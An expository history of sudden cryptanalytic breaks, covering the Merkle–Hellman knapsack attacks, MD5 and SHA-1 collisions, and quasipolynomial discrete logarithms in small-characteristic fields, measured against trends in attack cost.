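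In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published an algorithm, now called LLL, that does something similar in any number of dimensions. Roughly, it subtracts whole multiples of earlier vectors from later ones and swaps two neighbours only when this brings a markedly shorter vector forward. This restriction on swaps ensures that it finishes in polynomial time. In n dimensions, the first vector it returns is at most 2^((n−1)/2) times as long as the shortest non-zero vector in the lattice. This guarantee is weak, but LLL usually does far better, and in low dimensions it usually finds the shortest vector.

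Lagarias and Odlyzko used LLL to attack subset sum directly. Their method represents the unknown message as a short vector in a lattice. In the example, the first public weight, 34, becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −34), with a 1 in its own position and the negated weight at the end. The third weight, 58, becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −58), and the other three follow the same pattern. The encrypted message becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 147). Adding the vectors for 34, 58 and 55 to this one gives (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), since the final entries cancel. The first five entries are the message, and no non-zero vector in the lattice is shorter. An attacker can therefore run LLL on the six vectors and check whether this vector appears in the output.

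This works best when the weights are large, because few combinations with small coefficients then cancel in the last entry by chance. The relevant measure is *density*, the number of weights divided by their size in bits. Brian LaMacchia, posting to the Cypherpunks mailing list as bal (1993), says that the original attacks work below a density of 0.6463, and that an improvement he helped make raised the limit to 0.9408. The recommended Merkle–Hellman key has 100 weights of about 202 bits, which gives a density of about 0.5.

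Those thresholds assume that the attacker can find the shortest vector. Lagarias and Odlyzko's proof for LLL requires weights of around n² bits, or 10,000 bits for a list of 100. But LLL did so much better in practice that Odlyzko advised designers to assume that attackers can find shortest vectors efficiently.

Ernest Brickell found another low-density attack at about the same time. Neither method depends on how the owner built the key, so a better disguise doesn't help by itself.

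### Repairs and prizes

Shamir's attack applied only to lists that the owner had disguised once. Hellman told Kolata that he had always advised people to disguise their lists more than once, and that anyone considering a variant should wait at least a year. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer, first thought that choosing the modulus and multiplier more carefully would be enough to stop the attack, but according to Diffie he soon learned that it extended to a far larger class of schemes. Merkle, who had paid Shamir the $100, offered $1,000 to anyone who could break an *iterated* knapsack, one disguised several times.

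The first announced break of the repaired scheme, the iterated knapsack, didn't hold up. Adleman believed his method ran in polynomial time, but *Comments on the iterated knapsack attack* (1983), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, argued that two of the method's three steps take exponential time even for three iterations.

Brickell claimed the prize in the summer of 1984. Diffie writes that Brickell broke a knapsack with 100 weights and forty iterations in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer, though these figures may not be exact. Repairing the scheme with extra iterations also made the key more exposed to low-density attacks. Each new modulus must exceed the sum of the current list, and 100 random numbers below M add up to about 50M, so each extra round lengthens the weights by nearly six bits. After forty rounds, the weights have more than 400 bits and the density is below 0.25.

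Cryptanalysts broke other knapsack schemes in the same years, including the Graham–Shamir variant. In *Cryptanalytic Attacks on the Multiplicative Knapsack Cryptosystem*, Odlyzko (1984) broke variants of a second Merkle–Hellman scheme, as well as a fast signature scheme by Shamir. He gave heuristic arguments that the attacks work, but no proof.

The longest-lived of the well-known designs came from Benny Chor and Ronald Rivest, who concluded that a superincreasing list was too risky. Their *A Knapsack-Type Public Key Cryptosystem Based on Arithmetic in Finite Fields* (1988) instead used discrete logarithms in a field small enough for the owner to compute them. The public weights are disguised logarithms, so adding weights corresponds to multiplying elements of the field, and the owner decrypts by factoring a polynomial. One suggested version has 197 weights of about 183 bits each, which gives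 a density of about 1.08, above the range of the low-density attacks. In 1990 Odlyzko listed the scheme among the few knapsack schemes still unbroken. Serge Vaudenay broke it in 1998 for all the parameters its designers had proposed, by exploiting smaller fields inside the one the scheme uses.

### How large and how sudden

Shamir found his attack less than six years after the scheme was invented and less than four years after it was published. In *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Breaking the Basic Merkle-Hellman Cryptosystem*, Shamir (1983) calls its security a major open problem since 1976, but few people seem to have worked on it. Besides Merkle and Hellman, the people identified in the accounts above are Shamir, Zippel and Desmedt's team of three. Odlyzko adds R. Eier and H. Lagger, and says that they and Desmedt's team made many of the crucial observations before Shamir did. Eier and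 Lagger's paper dates from a conference that ended on 2 April 1982, less than three weeks before Shamir's discovery. Somebody else would probably have found the attack fairly soon if Shamir had not.

The press treated the break as a shock, with Dembart describing the code in a syndicated newspaper report as "previously thought to be unbreakable". Odlyzko remembers that experts had been highly suspicious of knapsacks from the start. He wrote this after the break, so hindsight may have affected his memory, but the 1978 attack by Shamir and Zippel is a documented early warning. That attack required knowing the modulus, but in 1982 an attacker no longer needed it.

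The jump was modest when measured in bits. The generic attack on 100 weights takes about 2^50 steps, so a new attack at that size could save at most about 50 bits, or 75 years of falling hardware prices at 18 months per bit. Brickell's break of the iterated scheme took about an hour on a Cray-1, which at 80 million cycles a second is about 2^38 cycles. That is a saving of 12 bits, or 18 years. If we also count sorting the stored sums, the generic attack takes about 2^57 operations and the saving is 19 bits, or 28 years. These numbers are small because the recommended key was small by modern standards. For the basic scheme, the running time of the best attack fell from exponential to polynomial, so longer keys couldn't restore its security.

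The attacks did not solve the general subset sum problem. Shamir's attack solves only instances built by disguising a superincreasing list, and the low-density attacks don't work on dense lists. In 1989 Russell Impagliazzo and Moni Naor published cryptographic schemes that are provably as secure as subset sum and don't depend on disguising an easy instance as a hard one.

Hiding an easy instance doesn't always lead to a break, though. The McEliece scheme of 1978 disguises an easily decoded error-correcting code as a general one. Diffie found its resemblance to the knapsacks frightening, but attacks on its modern version, Classic McEliece, have improved only slowly.

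## Collisions in MD5 and SHA-1, 1993–2020

Designers build hash functions from dozens of small scrambling steps, without a simple hidden structure like the one Shamir found in Merkle and Hellman's keys. Cryptanalysts still broke two of the most widely used ones, MD5, which Ronald Rivest published in 1992, and SHA-1, which NIST issued in 1995. In August 2004 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang of Shandong University presented an MD5 collision, two messages with the same hash. Six months later Wang and two colleagues had an attack on SHA-1 as well, but nobody produced an actual SHA-1 collision until 2017.

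### The birthday bound

It should be infeasible to find two messages with the same hash (a collision), or to find a different message with the same hash as an existing one (a *second preimage*). The difference matters for digital signatures, because a signer signs the hash of a document rather than the document itself. An attacker who can find collisions can prepare a harmless document and a harmful one with the same hash, get the first signed, and attach the signature to the second. An attacker who can find second preimages doesn't need to prepare the first document, and can reuse the signature on any document that somebody has already signed.

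Second preimages are much harder to find, because the attacker must match one particular output. For an n-bit hash this takes about 2^n attempts, or 2^128 for MD5 and 2^160 for SHA-1.

A collision can be between any two outputs, so the generic attack needs only about 2^(n/2) attempts. This *birthday bound* is about 2^64 for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1. With q outputs there are about q²/2 pairs, and the chance that none of them matches is about e^(−q²/2^(n+1)), which falls to one half when q is about 1.18 × 2^(n/2). By the same calculation, a group of only 23 people, which contains 253 pairs, has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. The first collision takes √(π/2) × 2^(n/2) attempts on average, according to *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017).

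Storing 2^64 outputs of 16 bytes each would take almost 300 exabytes, but an attacker can avoid this by computing chains in which each output becomes the next input. If two chains reach the same value, all their later values match too. The attacker stops each chain at an output with some rare pattern, stores only these endpoints, and looks for two that match.

Finding an MD5 collision by brute force takes about 2^64 hash computations, which was already few enough that a project called MD5CRK was attempting it in 2004. The project stopped when Wang's team presented a collision.

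### Inside SHA-1

MD5 and SHA-1 both split a message into 512-bit blocks and keep a running value, which starts from a public constant. A *compression function* combines the running value with each block to produce the next running value, and the value after the last block is the hash. If two messages of equal length reach the same running value, an attacker can append the same text to both and the hashes will still match.

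SHA-1's running value consists of five 32-bit words, a to e. Each block supplies 16 message words, and a formula expands them to 80, one for each step. A step adds a rotated copy of a, a function of b, c and d, the word e, the message word and a constant. The sum becomes the new a, and the old values of a to d each move along one place. The 80 steps form four rounds of 20, which differ in how they combine b, c and d.

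SHA-0, which NIST issued in 1993 and replaced two years later, is the same except that its expansion formula lacks a one-bit rotation.

### Wang's method

Karpman (2017), in *Recent advances on SHA-1 collision attacks*, describes the basic idea of a differential attack, in which the attacker fixes a difference between two messages and tries many pairs that have it. This is hopeless for almost all differences, because the scrambling spreads a small change across the whole running value. Wang's contribution was to choose the difference well and then steer the computation so that the difference cancels.

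Suppose two messages differ in one bit of the word used in a particular step. This changes one bit of the variable a. Over the next five steps the changed bit passes through b, c, d and e, and the attacker cancels its effect with matching differences in the next five message words. After six steps the two computations agree again, which cryptographers call a *local collision*. An attack combines many local collisions.

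The attacker can't start local collisions at arbitrary steps, because the first 16 message words determine the other 64. In SHA-0, a list of 80 zeros and ones records where the local collisions start, and only 2^16 such lists obey the expansion formula. In SHA-1, the extra rotation spreads the differences over all 32 bit positions and raises the number of candidates to 2^512. *Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1* (Wang, Yin and Yu, 2005) narrowed the search to at most 2^38 candidates by considering only those with differences concentrated in a few neighbouring columns of bits.

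A *differential path* lists the difference between the two computations at every step. Each local collision in the last three rounds succeeds with a probability of roughly one in eight, so a path with 27 or more of them offers no advantage over the birthday bound. Earlier researchers had also imposed three restrictions. No local collision could be under way at the start or unfinished at the end. Nor could two begin at the same bit position in consecutive early steps, because the first round's function made such a path impossible.

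Multi-block attacks had already relaxed the first restriction, but the best path for only 54 of SHA-1's 80 steps still needed 24 local collisions in those rounds. Wang and her colleagues dropped all three restrictions and found a path through all 80 steps that needed 25 local collisions there.

That path was still impossible at the beginning, so they rebuilt its first 16 steps by hand. They used carries and the first round's function, which can pass on a difference, reverse its sign or absorb it. Adding 1 to binary 0111 gives 1000, so a numerical difference of 1 can change four bits, and the attacker can use the extra changes to cancel unwanted ones elsewhere. Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, call this flexibility a "huge breakthrough". The attack uses two blocks to deal with the unfinished local collisions at the end. The first leaves a small difference in the running value,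 and the second produces the opposite difference, which cancels it.

The attacker lists the conditions the computation must meet to follow the path. Each condition requires a bit of the running value to be 0, 1, or equal to another bit. A random message meets each condition with probability one half, so meeting k conditions takes about 2^k attempts.

Modifying the message satisfies the conditions in the first 16 steps with almost no work, because each of these steps uses a message word that the attacker can still choose freely. If a bit comes out wrong, the attacker corrects it by adding the right power of two to that word or subtracting it. Later words depend on earlier ones, so correcting a later step disturbs an earlier one, but the attacker can sometimes change several words together so that the disturbance cancels, as in a local collision.

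For SHA-1, this kind of correction worked up to step 22. The chosen path had 71 conditions in the last three rounds. Wang and her colleagues estimated that, by using the corrections and abandoning each failed attempt as early as possible, they could find a full collision in fewer than 2^69 hash operations.

The method worked much better on MD5 than on SHA-0, and Wang, Yu and Yin explain why in *Efficient Collision Search Attacks on SHA-0*. The conditions that remain after step 16 are concentrated in steps 17 and 18 in MD5, where message modification can still satisfy them, but are spread over many later steps in SHA-0.

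### MD5 and SHA-0

Researchers found weaknesses in MD5 almost from the start. In 1993, Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found collisions in its compression function, and in 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a different kind of collision there. Both attacks required a starting value other than MD5's public constant, so neither produced two messages with the same MD5 hash, and the software industry kept deploying MD5.

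Wang announced collisions for MD5 and three other hash functions, including its predecessor MD4, at an informal session of the Crypto 2004 conference. Wang's team later put the chance of success per attempt at 2^(−37), and said an idea from the SHA-1 attack would raise it to 2^(−32). According to Financial Cryptography's *How to Break MD5 and Other Hash Functions* (2005), the team needed an hour on an IBM supercomputer. By March 2005 the Czech cryptographer Vlastimil Klima, who had tried to reverse-engineer the results, claimed he could find a collision in eight hours on a 1.6 GHz laptop. An attack from 2009 needs about 2^16 calls to the compression function, which take a small fraction of a second.

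Attacks on SHA-0 improved more gradually. Wang found an attack requiring 2^58 operations in 1997, and Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux independently found the same differential path by computer search a year later. Eli Biham and Rafi Chen reduced the work to 2^56 operations by using *neutral bits*, message bits that an attacker can flip without violating the conditions in the early steps, so that each flip gives another candidate with almost no extra work. In August 2004 Joux announced the first actual collision, which took about 2^51 operations and 80,000 hours of processor time. Wang's new method then reduced the work to 2^39 operations.

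The table gives the cost, in bits, of the best published collision attack on each full function in the years when it changed.

| Year | MD5 | SHA-0 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday bound | 64 | 80 | 80 |
| 1997 | | 58 | |
| 2004 | 37 | 51 | |
| 2005 | 32 | 39 | 69 |
| 2008 | | 33.6 | |
| 2009 | 16 | | |
| 2013 | | | 61 (64.7 on a GPU) |
| 2020 | | | 61.2 on a GPU |

### Twelve years to a SHA-1 collision

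In *SHA-1 Broken*, Schneier wrote that the 2^69 attack put "a bullet into SHA-1" for digital signatures, though not for uses where collisions don't matter. But 2^69 operations were infeasible in 2005, and the attack's complexity remained an estimate.

Lower estimates followed. In August 2005 Wang, Andrew Yao and Frances Yao announced an improvement to about 2^63 but didn't publish a full attack. In 2009 an Australian team claimed 2^52, then withdrew the paper because the estimate was wrong. Leurent and Peyrin's table of SHA-1 results omits both claims, and its next entry after 2^69 is an attack that Marc Stevens published in 2013. Schneier (2005), in *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1*, had argued for writing working software because it would expose hidden problems and improvements in the attack.

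In the meantime, researchers tested their techniques on versions of SHA-1 with fewer than the full 80 steps. They found collisions for 64 steps in 2006, with an attack complexity of 2^35, for 70 steps in 2007, with 2^44, and for 75 steps in 2011, with 2^57.7.

Stevens's 2013 attack on full SHA-1 required an estimated 2^61 operations. Earlier analysts had mostly treated local collisions separately and approximated how they interact, whereas Stevens calculated the highest possible success probability exactly by considering all paths with a given set of differences. *Freestart collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, 2015) reported a collision for the compression function alone, found in ten days on 64 graphics processors (GPUs). Researchers had obtained the same kind of result for MD5 in the 1990s. Based on the 2015 result, the paper projected that a full collision would cost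 $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing time. The industry body that sets rules for website certificates was considering a proposal to continue issuing SHA-1 certificates through 2016, and the proposal's sponsors withdrew it almost immediately.

The full collision, known as SHAttered, came in February 2017. Stevens and colleagues at the Dutch research institute CWI and at Google spent about 6,500 processor-years on the first block and 100 GPU-years on the second. The second block had to start from the exact running value produced by the first, and their best path for it turned out to have no solution in its first few steps. Several attempts to repair the path made the attack too slow or left too little freedom in the message. They eventually used a SAT solver, a general-purpose program for solving logical constraints, to find a replacement for the first eight steps.

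The team estimated that its work was equivalent to 2^63.1 SHA-1 computations, more than Stevens's estimate of 2^61. The figure can be higher without the attack being worse, because the unit is the time one SHA-1 computation takes on the same machine, and GPUs speed up plain hashing more than they speed up a complicated attack. The expected work was 2^64.7 in GPU units, but the team was lucky and found the second block after about 40% of the expected work. The second block would have cost $560,000 at Amazon's list prices, or about $110,000 for an attacker who waited for cheap spare capacity.

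Leurent and Peyrin made the search roughly ten times faster by using the degrees of freedom in the message more efficiently. By 2020, a SHA-1 collision took about 2^61.2 GPU units of computation and cost about $11,000. Anthropic reported a further, small improvement on SHA-1 in 2026.

Using MD5 and SHA-1 together adds little protection. The combined output has 288 bits, which suggests that finding a collision would take 2^144 computations, but Leurent and Peyrin estimate 2^67.2, or $720,000. Following an idea of Joux's, an attacker finds 64 SHA-1 collisions in a row, each offering two versions of a piece of the message. This gives 2^64 messages with the same SHA-1 hash, enough for two of them to have the same MD5 hash as well. Finding the 64 collisions accounts for nearly all of the cost.

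### Chosen-prefix collisions

The collisions described so far are of limited use to an attacker because the two messages must begin and end identically and can differ only in blocks of random-looking data. SHAttered produced two PDF files showing different pictures only by exploiting details of the JPEG format so that a viewer would read the same data in two ways.

In a *chosen-prefix collision*, the attacker chooses two different beginnings, such as those of two certificates with different names, and computes data to append to each so that the hashes match. Leurent and Peyrin (2019), in *From Collisions to Chosen-Prefix Collisions*, note that such collisions are usually much harder to produce than ordinary collisions but have a far larger practical impact.

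Two messages with arbitrary beginnings will have an arbitrary difference between their running values, but differential paths can remove only certain differences. The attacker therefore starts with a birthday search, adding random blocks to both messages until the difference is in a set S of removable differences, which takes about √(π × 2^n/|S|) attempts. Further blocks then remove the difference piece by piece.

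The birthday search takes less computation when more differences can be removed. In 2013 Stevens knew 192 removable differences for SHA-1, for which the formula gives about 2^77, only slightly below the generic 2^80. Leurent and Peyrin removed a difference gradually over as many as 11 blocks, which enlarged the set to about 2^38 and reduced the birthday search to about 2^62. Their estimate for the whole attack fell to 2^67.1 in 2019 and to 2^63.4 in 2020.

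Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published a chosen-prefix attack on MD5 in 2007. A year later, Stevens and six colleagues used it against the system that secures websites. Browsers trust a site if a certificate authority has signed its certificate, and some authorities still signed MD5 hashes. The team built two certificates with the same hash, an ordinary website certificate and one that would make its holder a certificate authority. They got an authority to sign the first and copied the signature to the second, which in principle let them impersonate any secure website. The collision took about 2^49 MD5 computations on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles.

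Four years later, in May 2012, researchers found the espionage malware Flame on computers in the Middle East. It infected Windows machines by posing as an official update with a forged signature. Stevens had developed a way to detect a collision attack from just one of the two colliding messages, and his analysis showed that Flame's makers had used a chosen-prefix attack on MD5 that was secret at the time. Somebody had evidently done cryptanalysis in private, but this doesn't show that they were ahead of public researchers, who had published a chosen-prefix attack five years before.

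Leurent and Peyrin carried out the first chosen-prefix collision on SHA-1 with 900 rented GPUs over two months. They paid about $75,000 and estimated that the same attack would cost $45,000 after prices fell. They used it against PGP, an encryption system in which users vouch for one another by signing each other's keys. They made one key in a victim's name and another with the attacker's name and picture, so that a signature on the second was also valid for the first. They estimated that in 2010, when no hash function was more widely used than SHA-1, an attacker could have done the same for a few million dollars.

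Even a chosen-prefix attacker has to prepare both messages. Financial Cryptography's *Shandong team attacks SHA-1* (2005) noted that there was apparently still no attack that could find a match for somebody else's existing document. Nobody has since published a feasible one for MD5 or SHA-1.

### How sudden the breaks were

MD5 comes closest to a sudden break. A single announcement reduced the work needed to find a collision from 2^64 to about 2^37 hash computations. At 18 months per bit, it would take 40 years of cheaper hardware to match that 27-bit drop. The new attack was also practical immediately. But den Boer and Bosselaers had published their results eleven years earlier and Dobbertin eight, so anyone choosing a hash function in the late 1990s had good reason to avoid MD5, even though those results didn't allow anyone to predict when a collision would be found or how much computation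 it would take.

SHA-1 lost 11 bits of collision security in 2005, or about 16 years on the same scale. Stevens's 2013 attack removed eight more, and cheaper hardware between 2005 and 2017 was equivalent to another eight. Mathematics and hardware therefore contributed about equally to turning the theoretical break into a real collision. The date of the collision wasn't much of a surprise. In 2012, Schneier forecast that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. Stevens and colleagues cite this forecast, and their own figures for 2017 are of the same order.

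Of the three hash functions, only SHA-0 has a usable trend before Wang's new method. Joux's attack took 2^51 operations, and Wang's, about six months later, took 2^39. The work required had fallen by 2.6 bits a year from the birthday bound in 1993 to Joux's attack, so by AI Impacts' formula the further 12-bit drop to Wang's attack is a discontinuity of only about four years. If the trend starts with the first real attack in 1997, the rate is one bit a year and the discontinuity is 11 or 12 years, just past AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial one.

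The three breaks also came from one set of techniques that Wang had been developing since at least 1997, so they are better counted as one discontinuity than as three. With these techniques, MD5 collisions could be found in hours, but SHA-1 collisions remained impractical for twelve years, because MD5 started with 16 fewer bits of security and its remaining conditions were easier to satisfy.

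## Discrete logarithms in small-characteristic fields, 2013–2014

Between December 2012 and June 2013, a few new ideas made discrete logarithms in small-characteristic fields so much easier to compute that cryptographers gave up on these fields. This break was more basic than those of MD5 and SHA-1, which were individual designs whose users could move to another hash function, because many schemes relied on the discrete logarithm problem being hard. The benchmark algorithm for these fields had dated from 1984, and *Indiscreet logarithms in finite fields of small characteristic* (Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel, 2016) describes progress before the break as "essentially static for nearly thirty years".

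### Finite fields and pairings

The discrete logarithm of 55 to the base 2, modulo 101, is 37, because 2^37 leaves a remainder of 55 when divided by 101. Computing such a power is quick even when the numbers have hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a quick way to recover the exponent in general.

Remainders modulo a prime p form a *finite field*, a finite set whose elements we can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). Every finite field has p^n elements for some prime p, called its *characteristic*. If n is 1, the field is a *prime field*. The elements of a field with 2^n elements are polynomials of degree less than n whose coefficients are 0 or 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. To multiply two elements, we multiply the polynomials and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed polynomial of degree n. If that polynomial is X³ + X + 1, for example, X³ becomes X + 1. A small-characteristic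 field has a small p, such as 2 or 3, and a large n. A 923-bit field has about 2^923 elements.

Cryptographers had avoided these fields after 1984, when Don Coppersmith published a fast algorithm for characteristic 2. They returned to them around 2001 because of *pairings*. A pairing e maps two points on an elliptic curve to an element of a finite field, and satisfies e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab). This lets three people agree on a secret by publishing one message each. If they publish aP, bP and cP, each can compute e(P, P)^(abc). Pairings also make identity-based encryption possible, in which a person's name or email address serves as the public key.

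But a pairing also helps attackers. Anyone who knows P and sP can compute e(P, Q) and e(sP, Q) = e(P, Q)^s, so solving a discrete logarithm in the field reveals s. For most curves, the field is far too large for this attack to be practical. Supersingular curves have a much smaller field, which makes the pairing efficient, but designers must check that discrete logarithms there are still infeasible. According to *Breaking '128-bit Secure' Supersingular Binary Curves* (Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel, 2014), designers used Coppersmith's algorithm for this check.

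### Index calculus

All the fast attacks on discrete logarithms in finite fields use a method called *index calculus*, which has three steps. We can carry them out by hand to find the discrete logarithm of 55 modulo 101.

1. Collect relations among small elements. 2^7 is 128, which leaves 27, or 3³. Three times the logarithm of 3 is therefore 7, up to multiples of 100, because the powers of 2 repeat every 100 steps.
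2. Solve the resulting linear equations. Here there is only one, and its solution is 69, since 3 × 69 = 207.
3. Express the target in terms of small elements. Twice 55 is 110, which leaves 9, or 3². The logarithm of 55 is therefore 2 × 69 − 1 = 137, which is equivalent to 37.

A real attack may involve millions of small elements and needs about as many relations. In a small-characteristic field, the small elements are polynomials of low degree. The target rarely factors into such polynomials directly, so the attacker rewrites it as a product of somewhat simpler polynomials, then rewrites each of those, and so on, in a process called the *descent*.

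Random elements seldom factor into small pieces. Allowing larger pieces makes success more likely, but then the attacker needs more relations and has a bigger system to solve. The cost of the best compromise lies between polynomial and exponential, and cryptographers describe it as

L(α) = e^(c (ln Q)^α (ln ln Q)^(1−α)),

where Q is the number of elements in the field and c is a constant, up to a correction that vanishes as Q grows. If α is 0 the cost is polynomial in the number of bits, and if α is 1 it is exponential. For a 4,892-bit field with c = 1, and ignoring the correction, L(1/2) is about 2^240, L(1/3) is 2^88 and L(1/4) is 2^53.

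Basic index calculus runs in time L(1/2). Coppersmith reduced this to L(1/3), with c between 1.53 and 1.59, by building relations from lower-degree polynomials, which are more likely to factor. By the same rough formula, attacking a 4,892-bit field this way takes about 2^134 operations, so rating such a field at 128 bits of security looked reasonable.

### Relations almost for free

Coppersmith's successors still relied on chance to find polynomials that factor. In early 2013 Antoine Joux, and independently Faruk Göloğlu, Robert Granger, Gary McGuire and Jens Zumbrägel, found a way to construct polynomials that are certain to factor.

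Joux's version starts from a textbook identity. If q is a power of the characteristic, X^q − X is the product of X − μ over all q elements μ of the field with q elements. For q = 3, this says that X³ − X = X(X − 1)(X − 2), with coefficients modulo 3. Replacing X with (αX + β)/(γX + δ) and clearing denominators gives a new identity for each choice of the four constants. One side is a product of q + 1 linear factors (a few may be constants). The other side is

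(αX + β)^q (γX + δ) − (αX + β)(γX + δ)^q.

This polynomial has high degree, but the only high power in it is X^q, because in characteristic p the q-th power of a sum is the sum of the q-th powers. The attacker represents the field so that X^q equals a ratio of two polynomials of low degree, for example at most two. Substituting that ratio leaves a polynomial of degree three, which splits into linear factors about one time in six. Each time it splits, the attacker gets a relation among linear polynomials.

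For q = 256, a random polynomial of degree q + 1 splits into linear factors with probability about 2^(−1692). In the new method, the polynomial of this degree on one side of each equation always splits, and the attacker can find the logarithms of all the linear polynomials in polynomial time.

The descent was now the slowest step. *A new index calculus algorithm* (Joux, 2013) also introduced a descent for low-degree polynomials that works by solving systems of quadratic equations. This descent slows as the degree rises, whereas the older one speeds up, and combining them reduced the total running time to L(1/4).

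That June, *A quasi-polynomial algorithm for discrete logarithm in finite fields of small characteristic* (Barbulescu, Gaudry and colleagues, 2013) applied the identity to the descent itself. To eliminate a polynomial P of degree D, the attacker substitutes P for X. One side of the equation becomes a product of factors P + v, where v is a constant. The other side has a degree only a few times D, and the attacker keeps the equation if that side factors into polynomials of degree at most D/2. Given enough such equations, linear algebra cancels the unwanted factors and leaves P as a product of polynomials with at most half its degree.

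Each such step takes polynomial time and replaces one polynomial with polynomially many of half the degree, so about log₂ n rounds are enough, where n is the number of bits. The total running time is n^(O(log n)), which is quasipolynomial and eventually smaller than L(α) for any α above zero.

### Heuristics and proofs

These running times were *heuristic*, meaning they depended on unproved assumptions that seemed true in practice. The assumptions were that the attacker can find a representation of the field in which X^q is a simple ratio, that the low-degree side of each equation factors about as often as a random polynomial of the same degree, and that the equations are independent enough to have a unique solution.

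In 2014 Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel found a different quasipolynomial algorithm that doesn't need the assumption about factoring. It splits a polynomial of even degree into quadratics over a larger field, rewrites one quadratic as a product of linear polynomials, and maps the result back to the original field. They proved that it works whenever the field has a suitable representation, as infinitely many fields of each characteristic do. Joux (2017) still described the efficient practical algorithms as heuristic.

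Kleinjung and Wesolowski (2019), in *Discrete logarithms in quasi-polynomial time in finite fields of fixed characteristic*, proved that discrete logarithms in any field of p^n elements can be computed in expected time (pn)^(2 log₂ n + O(1)), which is quasi-polynomial when p is fixed. The best proven bound had been L(1/2), from 1987. Their algorithm represents the field using an elliptic curve, and they proved that a suitable curve always exists after a modest enlargement of the field. *A provably quasi-polynomial algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem in finite fields* (2022) presents another rigorous algorithm, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

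### Record computations

The largest small-characteristic field in which anyone had computed a discrete logarithm was 127 bits in 1984, 613 bits in 2005, and 923 bits in 2012. The table lists later records.

| Date | Field size (bits) | Computed by | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2013 | 1,778 | Joux | under 220 |
| 19 February 2013 | 1,971 | Göloğlu, Granger, McGuire, Zumbrägel | 3,132 |
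| 22 March 2013 | 4,080 | Joux | under 14,100 |
| 11 April 2013 | 6,120 | Göloğlu, Granger, McGuire, Zumbrägel | 750 |
| 21 May 2013 | 6,168 | Joux | under 550 |
| 31 January 2014 | 9,234 | Granger, Kleinjung, Zumbrägel | about 400,000 |
| July 2019 | 30,750 | Granger, Kleinjung, Lenstra, Wesolowski, Zumbrägel | 25.5 million |

*Solving a 6120-bit DLP on a Desktop Computer* (Göloğlu, Granger and colleagues, 2013) reports a computation that took one core-month, which is feasible on a desktop computer.

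These figures somewhat exaggerate the progress because the teams chose fields with helpful symmetries. Granger, Kleinjung and colleagues (2020) say in *Computation of a 30750-Bit Binary Field Discrete Logarithm* that they chose the 30,750-bit field specifically to set a record. A symmetry of that field relates the logarithms of up to 3,075 small elements at a time, which reduced the number of unknowns from 2^30 to 349,185.

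A fairer comparison uses fields of 2^n elements with n prime, which lack these shortcuts. The record for these fields rose from 809 bits in April 2013, set with an older algorithm, to 1,279 bits in October 2014. At the average rate since 1984, about 23 bits a year, that increase would have taken 20 years. AI Impacts' formula gives a discontinuity of 18 or 19 years. This probably understates the break, because the 1,279-bit computation took less than four core-years, and a larger effort could have gone further. Across all small-characteristic fields, the record rose from 923 to 9,234 bits, which equals nearly 300 years of progress at the earlier rate.

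The 2013 records used methods that take L(1/4) or L(1/3) time, and almost none of this early progress came from the quasipolynomial algorithms. The 2019 computation was the first large test of applying a quasipolynomial descent repeatedly. The descent by Barbulescu and colleagues has the best growth rate, but apparently no record had used it by then.

### From 128 bits to 59

The fields that pairing schemes used lacked the symmetries that made the record computations easy, so it was unclear at first whether those schemes were in danger. One popular supersingular curve, rated at 128 bits of security, leads to a 4,892-bit field. Gora Adj, Alfred Menezes and two colleagues analysed the curve in 2013 and suggested that the new algorithms didn't affect its security.

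Granger and colleagues then found a more flexible way to represent the field, which allowed a smaller q and made the new methods much faster. In February 2014 they estimated that the attack would take 2^40 core-seconds, or about 35,000 core-years, mostly to solve a linear system with 2^28 unknowns. They converted this estimate to about 2^59 modular multiplications, or 59 bits of security.

At 18 months per bit, the drop from 128 to 59 bits equals 104 years of falling hardware prices. The 59-bit figure counts multiplications, each of which takes nearly two microseconds. In processor cycles, the attack takes about 2^71, so the drop is 57 bits, or 86 years. The estimate also leaves out communication between processors, and another method of extrapolation gave 2^42 seconds. The drop still equals more than half a century of falling hardware prices by any of these measures. By 2016, Granger and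 colleagues considered even 59 bits much too high because of their quasipolynomial algorithm.

They also fully broke another proposal rated at 128 bits, which uses a different kind of curve and a 4,404-bit field. Adj and colleagues had estimated its security at no more than 94.6 bits. The computation took 52,240 core-hours, or about six core-years. A third field, with characteristic 3 and 4,841 bits, was also meant to provide 128-bit security. Estimates of its security fell from 111 bits before the new algorithms to 73.7 bits in 2013. In 2016, Adj, Menezes and colleagues computed a discrete logarithm in it using about 200 core-years.

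Larger fields were an unattractive remedy. One later encryption proposal suggested fields of about 16,000 bits for 80 bits of security and 4 million bits for 128, on the very cautious assumption that an attack would take only as much computation as the polynomial-time first stage. The resulting schemes were far too slow to use. *Technical history of discrete logarithms in small characteristic finite fields* concludes that the discrete logarithm problem in small-characteristic fields is no longer suitable for cryptography.

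Granger and colleagues offer two guesses about why nobody found these methods earlier, even though the starting identity is so simple. First, Coppersmith's algorithm had pushed cryptographers towards other fields, so fewer people studied small characteristic until pairings revived interest in it. Second, researchers had got used to treating the polynomials in their relations as random. On that assumption, discrete logarithms should be about as hard in small-characteristic fields as in prime fields, so there seemed little reason to look for polynomials that factor unusually well.

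### Prime fields and ordinary elliptic curves

The break didn't extend to prime fields, which are more widely used. Their elements are whole numbers modulo a prime p rather than polynomials, and raising an element to the p-th power gives the same element back. Nobody has found a counterpart to the identity for X^q − X that makes one side of a relation factor automatically while keeping the other side small. Granger and colleagues expect that a similar break for prime fields would require fundamentally new ideas.

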